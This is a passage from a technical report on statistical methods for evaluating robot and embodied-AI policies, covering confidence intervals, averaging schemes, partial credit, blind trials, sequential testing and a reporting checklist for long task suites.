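For short tabletop tasks, there is fairly encouraging evidence that simulation can rank policies correctly. NVIDIA, which runs the RoboLab leaderboard, reports that its simulated rankings correlate strongly with those of RoboArena, a distributed test on physical robots (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, *RoboArena*, 2025). Like the correlations in earlier sections, this one supports using RoboLab to choose between policies, but not to predict their exact success rates on physical robots.

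The correlation between simulated and physical results may also fail for a model that takes a long time to choose actions. Specialised policies typically choose quickly, so they lose little when the environment no longer pauses between actions. GPT-6 Astra spent about 90% of each physical humanoid run deliberating. Pausing the simulator during deliberation removes one of the model's main handicaps, and a comparison among fast policies would not reveal this.

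Robots' Last Exam directly compared success rates on a physical two-armed robot and its simulated copy, with matching cameras, dimensions and success criteria. GPT-6 Astra wrote control programs for pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. The programs were debugged in simulation, and the same versions were then run on both robots. The physical robot succeeded in 85.6% of trials, and its success rate on each task was 8 to 13 percentage points below the simulated robot's.

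That is good agreement for liquids and flexible bags, which are difficult to simulate. The team also compared physical measurements, such as the area of writing left on the board, because two successful runs can look quite different. But the tasks were short, the programs had already worked in simulation, and the robot was different from the one in the main test. These results therefore don't validate the simulation of a latte task that takes hours and dozens of dependent actions. Cai and colleagues likewise conclude that researchers have shown that simulation predicts real results for short tabletop tasks, but haven't shown this for long household activities.

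Tests on hardware still give much lower figures on hard tasks. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best language model fully finishes one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC's physical robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. These figures include the failed attempts:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt / success rate.

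At a 10% success rate, a single attempt therefore costs about $11.50 and lasts about three minutes. Most of the $115 per completed task pays for failed attempts, so the cost would fall quickly if the model became more reliable, even if it got no faster. Playground projects that if progress continues at the pace since September, the model could finish nine in ten of these tasks within a year, at about $12 each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it could finish only about a quarter of them.

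Better models are also harder to evaluate. Paxton (2026) quotes the roboticist Jason Ma as saying that "evaluation is the bottleneck", since a capable model has to run for a long time before its results become informative. Distinguishing a robot that fails 10% of the time from one that fails 5% takes hundreds of trials. On the G1 humanoid, where picking up a toy took more than an hour, 300 trials would take one robot at least twelve days of continuous running.

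## How results on long task suites are reported

Long trials take a long time to run, so many published success rates come from only 10 to 30 episodes per task. Yuan and colleagues ran Plan4MC 30 times on each of its 40 tasks. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 30 episodes, its measured rate is 40%, but the same agent could easily succeed in 9 or 15 of another 30.

### What 30 episodes can establish

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. It contains every true rate *p* for which the measured rate *p̂* lies within *z* standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and *n* is the number of episodes. Solving for *p* gives the two limits:

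[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Twelve successes in 30 episodes give a 95% interval (*z* = 1.96) of about 25% to 58%. With the 100 episodes per task that Fan and colleagues recommend, a measured rate of 40% gives an interval of 31% to 50%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many episodes. If two agents succeed about 40% of the time and each gets 30 episodes, their measured rates have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

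If an agent fails all 30 episodes of a task, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate has an upper limit of *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), or 11.4%, where *n* is the number of episodes and *z* is 1.96. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten episodes of the conveyor task from Artificial Analysis, which gives a lower limit of 72%.

When several models' attempts are pooled and all of them failed, the upper limit on the success rate applies to the models' average, and an individual model's rate could be higher. Ember-0, run by the robotics company XDOF, is a set of 16 tasks for a physical two-armed robot. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), earlier models had made 143 valid attempts to unfold a T-shirt without success before GPT-6.2 Astra managed it. The upper limit for 0 out of 143 is 2.6%, but a model that had made only 20 of those attempts could still have had a success rate of up to 16%.

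All these intervals assume that the labels are correct. Running more episodes doesn't remove errors by the success detector, which need the separate correction described earlier.

### Averages that reverse a ranking

A suite's overall score depends on what the evaluator averages over. In this invented example, two agents attempt four tasks, and one task has many more episodes than the others.

| Task | Group | Episodes | Agent X | Agent Y |
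|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | Animals | 100 | 60% | 50% |
| Shear a sheep | Animals | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| Hunt a pig | Animals | 10 | 40% | 70% |
| Find an ocean | Exploration | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| **Average over episodes** | | | **55.4%** | 50.0% |
| **Average over tasks** | | | 45.0% | **50.0%** |
| **Average over groups** | | | **46.7%** | 40.0% |

X has the higher success rate when every episode counts equally, because it is better at milking, which supplies 100 of the 130 episodes. Y has the higher rate when every task counts equally, but X leads again when exploration counts as much as all three animal tasks together.

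The right average depends on the purpose. Averaging over episodes makes sense if the mix of episodes matches how often people will want each task. Averaging over groups stops a category from dominating the result just because it has more task variations, which is a risk in MineDojo, where templates generated the 1,581 programmatic tasks. In Plan4MC's suite, all three averages are the same because each group has ten tasks and each task has 30 episodes.

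The weights can also be explicit. RoCo Challenge's *Onsite Experiments*, the rules for a 2026 robotics contest, combine three task scores as

(4*S*₁ + 2*S*₂ + 4*S*₃) / 10,

so the second task counts half as much as either of the others.

### Six cells or eight

*OpenRUA* reports its LIBERO-PRO results in equally weighted cells, one for each combination of a task group and a type of change (moved objects or an altered task). Some earlier systems published results for only three of the four task groups, so the comparison table gives a six-cell average for them and an eight-cell average for systems with complete results. A reader can easily compare these two averages by mistake.

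Harness VLA, running on Claude Opus 4.7, has these eight scores:

| | Object | Spatial | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects | 90% | 80% | 87% | 62% |
| Altered task | 88% | 94% | 87% | 71% |

Harness VLA averages 87.7% over the first six cells but 82.4% over all eight, because LIBERO-10 contains the longer tasks. OpenRUA averages 87.0% over all eight cells, so the paper correctly claims a lead of 4.6 points over Harness VLA. Comparing 87.0% with the 87.7% in the neighbouring column would wrongly suggest that OpenRUA was slightly behind.

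Raw counts also show when a ranking rests on a very small difference, which ranks alone would hide. NVIDIA prints them on its leaderboard beside the percentages. In the first set of results, the policy π0.5 ranks 15th with 142 successes in 420 episodes, and DreamZero ranks 16th with 140. Another set reverses their order, with 48 successes in 220 episodes for π0.5 and 58 for DreamZero.

### What each summary leaves out

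A plain mean allows strong tasks to hide a weak one. Crafter, a small two-dimensional survival game that Danijar Hafner released in 2021, uses a kind of geometric mean to prevent this. If *sᵢ* is the success rate on achievement *i*, in percent, and there are *N* achievements, the score is

exp((1/*N*) × Σ ln(1 + *sᵢ*)) − 1.

Applying the formula to results that *OpenRUA* lists for CaP-Bench, a suite of seven robot-arm tasks, changes the picture considerably:

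| System | Worst task | Plain mean | Crafter's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenRUA* with Claude Opus 5 | 94% | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Programs written by human experts | 47% | 82.6 | 80.5 |
| ASPIRE | 9% | 81.0 | 66.9 |
| CaP-Agent0 | 0% | 68.3 | 38.1 |

ASPIRE nearly matches the human-written programs on arithmetic mean success rate. But it succeeds in only 9% of episodes on a task involving a nut, compared with 80% for the human-written programs, and this low rate greatly reduces its geometric mean.

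Under this formula, raising the success rate on a task from 0% to 1% improves the score as much as raising it from 49% to 99%, because both changes double 1 + *sᵢ*. This suits a game in which reaching a rare achievement even once is informative, but it is a poor choice for a household robot. It also makes the score sensitive to luck when there are few episodes, since one lucky success in 30 raises the score more than an improvement from 49% to 99%.

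For XLand, DeepMind's large family of generated 3D games, researchers divided an agent's score on each game by a reference score from strong agents, then reported percentiles across games. If the 20th percentile is 0.3, the agent scored at least 0.3 on about 80% of the games. Low percentiles show when an agent excels at some games but fails at others. They don't show which games it fails, so two agents with the same 20th percentile may fail at entirely different ones. The scores also depend on which agents supplied the reference.

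The interquartile mean, which Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended for reinforcement learning in 2021, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. They apply it to individual training runs across all tasks, so that one extreme run doesn't dominate the average. However, the discarded results may be the interesting ones. Treating the eight Harness VLA cells as runs would drop 62% and 71% at the bottom and 90% and 94% at the top. The remaining four average 85.5%, higher than the plain mean of 82.4%, and none of them is from LIBERO-10.

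A performance profile is a curve rather than a single number. For every threshold *τ*, it gives the share of runs or tasks that scored above *τ*. Playground in effect reports one point on such a curve. On five robot benchmarks, the leading policy now succeeds at least 80% of the time on 43% of the tasks, compared with 25% of the tasks three months earlier. This figure is easy to interpret, but it would not change if a policy's success rate on a task rose from 10% to 75%. The full curve would show that improvement, but not which tasks had improved.

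Playground's main index is relative, much like BASALT's ratings. A policy's odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark are

10^(difference in rating / 400).

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2051 and the older policy π0 has about 1250, which gives odds of roughly 100 to 1 that Astra scores higher on a given benchmark. The odds don't measure how many more successes Astra has, because a policy that beat another by one point on every benchmark would also have very high odds. Unlike a plain mean, the index can sensibly combine benchmarks with incompatible scoring rules, but only the underlying success rates show whether the robot is useful. Some ratings also rest on little evidence, such as GPT-6.2 Sol's, which comes from a single robot benchmark.

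### Episodes, worlds and training runs

Running more episodes reduces only one kind of uncertainty. Suppose that researchers train *S* agents in the same way, with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a run's random choices), and that each agent plays the same *W* worlds *E* times. Ignoring interactions, the variance of the overall average is about

σ²(training)/*S* + σ²(world)/*W* + σ²(episode)/(*S* × *W* × *E*).

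Running more episodes in the same worlds would shrink only the last of the three terms, so the EviCraft analysis resampled its ten worlds instead of its individual runs.

MineDojo shows how much success rates can vary between training runs. Fan and colleagues trained three agents per method, each with a different seed, and tested each agent for 200 episodes. The agents trained with MineCLIP's attention variant had a success rate of 37.4 ± 40.8% at finding a Nether portal, where the second number is the spread across the three seeds. If all three agents had the same true success rate, chance would produce a spread of only about 3 points.

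Two entries elsewhere in the table, 9.9 ± 14.1 and 8.8 ± 12.4, have a standard deviation √2 times the mean. The population formula gives exactly this ratio when one of three runs has some success and the other two have none, so Fan and colleagues probably used that formula. If so, one of the portal agents must have succeeded in about 94% or 95% of its episodes while the other two averaged about 9%, and none of the three was close to 37%.

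Treating the 600 episodes as independent would give an interval of about 34% to 41%, which is far too narrow for a claim about the training method. An ordinary *t* interval based on three runs extends from below 0% to above 100%. A success rate can't take values outside 0% to 100%, but the interval's width fairly reflects how little three such runs establish about the method's average.

The bootstrap is a common way to get an interval without assuming a particular distribution. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the results, with replacement, recalculates the average, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues recommend resampling training runs separately within each task, which keeps the tasks fixed, so the interval does not measure how the agent would do on other tasks.

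The bootstrap also can't produce outcomes that never occurred. For an agent with 0 successes in 30 episodes, every resample contains 30 failures and the interval is 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson interval extends to 11.4%. With three seeds, about 30% of resamples leave out the one good portal agent.

The terms that matter depend on the claim. Plan4MC's 30 episodes per task measure one fixed set of trained skills. For each skill, Yuan and colleagues kept the model with the highest success rate on a smoothed training curve, so the results apply to a selected system, not a typical product of the training method. The results are still suitable for judging the released agent. Similarly, someone who tests a commercial language model can't retrain it, and needs no training term if the claim is only about that model.

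In Ember-0, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% over the 16 tasks, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The protocol calls for 30 trials of each task, or 480 in all. If both models had that many trials, the 95% interval for the 21.6-point rise extends about 6 points either way, so the improvement on these tasks is real. The interval for household manipulation in general would be wider, because results vary between tasks and 16 tasks are a small sample.

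### A *p*-value of 0.399

Fan and colleagues describe agents trained on MineCLIP's reward as competitive with agents trained on a hand-written one. The difference over the eight programmatic tasks was not statistically significant (*t*-test, *p* = 0.399), but this doesn't show that the two rewards work equally well.

The table of results is enough to reproduce the calculation. Subtracting the hand-written reward's success rate from MineCLIP's on each task gives these differences, in points:

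| Task | Difference |
|---|---|
| Milk a cow | +1.7 |
| Hunt a cow | +35.2 |
| Shear a sheep | −40.2 |
| Hunt a sheep | −33.8 |
| Fight a spider | −7.0 |
| Fight a zombie | −2.5 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | −12.0 |
| Fight an Enderman | −0.3 |

The mean is −7.4 and the standard deviation is 23.2, so

*t* = −7.4 / (23.2 / √8) ≈ −0.90,

which corresponds to the reported *p*-value. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −27 to +12 points. The data are therefore compatible with MineCLIP being 12 points better, no different, or 27 points worse.

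To support a claim of equality, researchers would first have to choose the largest difference they would consider negligible, say 5 points, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. With the same spread between tasks, they would need more than 80 tasks to get an interval that extends only 5 points either way.

The test also uses only each task's average, so it ignores differences between seeds. Even if the true average difference were zero, that figure would be a misleading summary, because MineCLIP's reward worked much better than the hand-written one for hunting cows and much worse for shearing sheep.

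### What earns partial credit

A percentage may not be a success rate at all. Robocurve, one of the robot-agent projects that *OpenRUA* cites, reported 97% over 120 trials, with 60% on 20 of them. If both figures counted plain successes, there would be 12 successes in those 20 trials and at most 100 in the rest:

(12 + 100) / 120 = 93.3%.

The 97% must therefore come from some other rule, possibly partial credit or unequal weighting. With partial credit, a score of 97% over 120 trials is 116.4 points, so even if the other 100 trials were perfect, the eight failures among the 20 harder trials would have to earn 4.4 points between them, an average of 55% credit each. With unequal weighting, the average would be 97% if the other trials were perfect and the 20 harder ones counted for 7.5% of the total instead of their 16.7% share of the trials. Both rules can be legitimate, but the arithmetic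 doesn't show which was used, and under either one 97% is not the share of jobs that the robot finished.

BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* sets out its partial score precisely. Each household task has a list of goal conditions, and

*Q* = (conditions that hold when the episode ends) / (all goal conditions).

The organisers rank entries by their average *Q* over 100 tasks. As with MCU's scores, an average *Q* of 0.37 doesn't show how many tasks the robot completed, so it isn't comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 37% success rate on BEHAVIOR tasks in the previous section.

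The formula gives every condition the same weight, however hard it is to achieve. If a task requires a cup in the sink, a plate in the sink and the tap off, and the tap starts off, a robot that does nothing scores 1/3. Splitting "the plate is clean and in the sink" into two conditions would change the score without changing the robot's behaviour. Because *Q* depends on the final state, a robot loses credit if it undoes its own work. In MineExplorer, by contrast, milestones stay passed once the agent has reached them.

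Partial credit for a step can depend on whether earlier steps succeeded. In the third RoCo task, the robot has to remove a wrong gear and then pick the right one, and it gets points for the second step only if the first succeeded. This prevents a robot from collecting points for easy later steps alone, but one early mistake can lose it the points for every step that follows. The score is therefore closer to a measure of full success and less useful for identifying which skills the robot has.

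Partial credit is most useful when full success is rare. If two robots complete none of their tasks, both have a success rate of zero, even if one regularly gets halfway through. Once robots complete most tasks, partial credit mainly raises the scores. A paper can report both the success rate and the partial-credit score.

### Which attempts count, and how long they last

Teams in RoCo have 30 minutes of testing time and may attempt more than four runs, but the organisers record only the best four results for each task. If a robot succeeds 40% of the time and has time for ten attempts, on average 85% of its four recorded results would be successes. The score is therefore not an estimate of how often the robot works, though a contest may reasonably reward the best performance a team can produce in half an hour.

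The BEHAVIOR Challenge forbids this kind of selection. Teams run their policy once on each of ten specified starting set-ups per task and report those runs. The simulator doesn't always produce the same outcome from the same start, so without this rule a team could rerun its failures until they succeeded. After the deadline, the organisers test the top five entries on ten further set-ups that the teams haven't seen.

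Results should also be reported with their time limits. Yuan and colleagues set each task's limit at twice the number of steps they estimated its initial plan would need, to allow for failures. When they halved the limit, Plan4MC's average success rate fell from 41.7% to 33.7% on the tree-cutting tasks and from 26.7% to 14.3% on the iron tasks. BEHAVIOR's limit is 1.5 times the average length of a human demonstration. Its evaluator also limits the policy's total computing time to one second per permitted simulator step, excluding a first query of up to ten minutes. A model that computes for an hour while the simulator is paused could therefore get a very different score under these rules.

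### Blind trials and matched starts

When a policy is tested on a physical robot, the evaluator can influence the result without meaning to. Someone who knows which policy is new may place a cup more conveniently for it or be more generous about what counts as a folded shirt. In a blind trial, the person who sets up the scene and judges the outcome doesn't know which policy is running, and the order is random. Random order also protects against gradual changes, such as a gripper wearing out over an afternoon. Toyota Research Institute's 2025 study of large behaviour models used blind, randomised trials, and RoboArena has evaluators compare pairs of policies without knowing which is which.

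Matched starting states make the comparison more precise. The evaluator arranges the objects in the same way for both policies, for example by overlaying a photograph of the first set-up on the live camera image. Suppose that two policies face the same 50 starts, with these invented results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 20 | 10 |
| A fails | 2 | 18 |

A succeeds in 60% and B in 44%. If the starts had been unrelated, the 95% interval for the 16-point difference would extend about 19 points either way and include zero. With matched starts, both succeeded or both failed in 38 pairs, which shows that much of the variation came from the difficulty of the start. The interval shrinks to about 13 points either way and excludes zero. EviCraft's matched worlds serve the same purpose in simulation, where making an exact copy takes almost no effort.

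### Stopping early without fooling yourself

If one policy is clearly better after 15 pairs of trials, running another 35 wastes robot time. But researchers who repeat an ordinary significance test and stop at the first significant result will find false differences too often. If they compared two identical policies and ran a 5% test after each of ten equal batches, they would report a difference about 19% of the time.

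Sequential tests allow continuous checking. A simple one for matched pairs works like a bet that A is better than B:

1. Start with 1 point.
2. Ignore pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail.
3. Multiply the points by 1.5 whenever only A succeeds, and by 0.5 whenever only B succeeds.
4. Stop and conclude that A is better if the total reaches 20.

If the policies are equally good, each multiplier is equally likely and their average is 1, so the bet has no expected profit. By a theorem about fair bets, the chance of *ever* reaching 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the researcher checks. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

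This flexibility makes the test less sensitive. The 10 wins and 2 losses in the table above would end on 14.4 points, short of the target, although an exact test with a sample size fixed in advance gives *p* ≈ 0.04. In 2025, David Snyder and colleagues proposed a more efficient test for comparing robot policies when the maximum number of trials is set beforehand.

Early stopping also distorts the measured success rates. A researcher who stops because agent A is far ahead tends to stop when A has been lucky, so the observed lead is likely to be too large. An ordinary Wilson interval doesn't correct for this.

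### Common practice and a checklist

Papers and leaderboards commonly report a mean success rate over a fixed number of episodes, usually weighting each task equally. Reinforcement learning papers commonly add a standard deviation over about three training runs. Contests often also prescribe the starting conditions, keep the tests hidden and require video, because entrants have an incentive to exploit loose rules.

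Other practices are still mostly recommendations. In 2024 guidance on testing robot policies, Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues complained that papers often gave a success rate with little information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or the criteria for success. They recommended statistical analysis, additional measures and a description of the failures. A few laboratories and shared evaluations use blind trials, but these are far from routine, and sequential tests are even rarer.

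A compact report of a long task suite would include:

- The success rule for each task, when the evaluator applies it, and who or what decides.
- Successes and attempts for every task, as counts.
- An interval for each main result, with a statement of whether it covers episodes, worlds, training runs or tasks.
- The result of every training run, if there are only a few.
- The averaging formula, its weights, and any tasks missing for some of the agents.
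- Full success and partial credit in separate columns.
- Limits on steps, computing time and retries, and the rule for choosing which runs to report.
- How the evaluator matched the starts, and whether the judges knew which agent they were watching.
- The planned number of trials, or the stopping rule.
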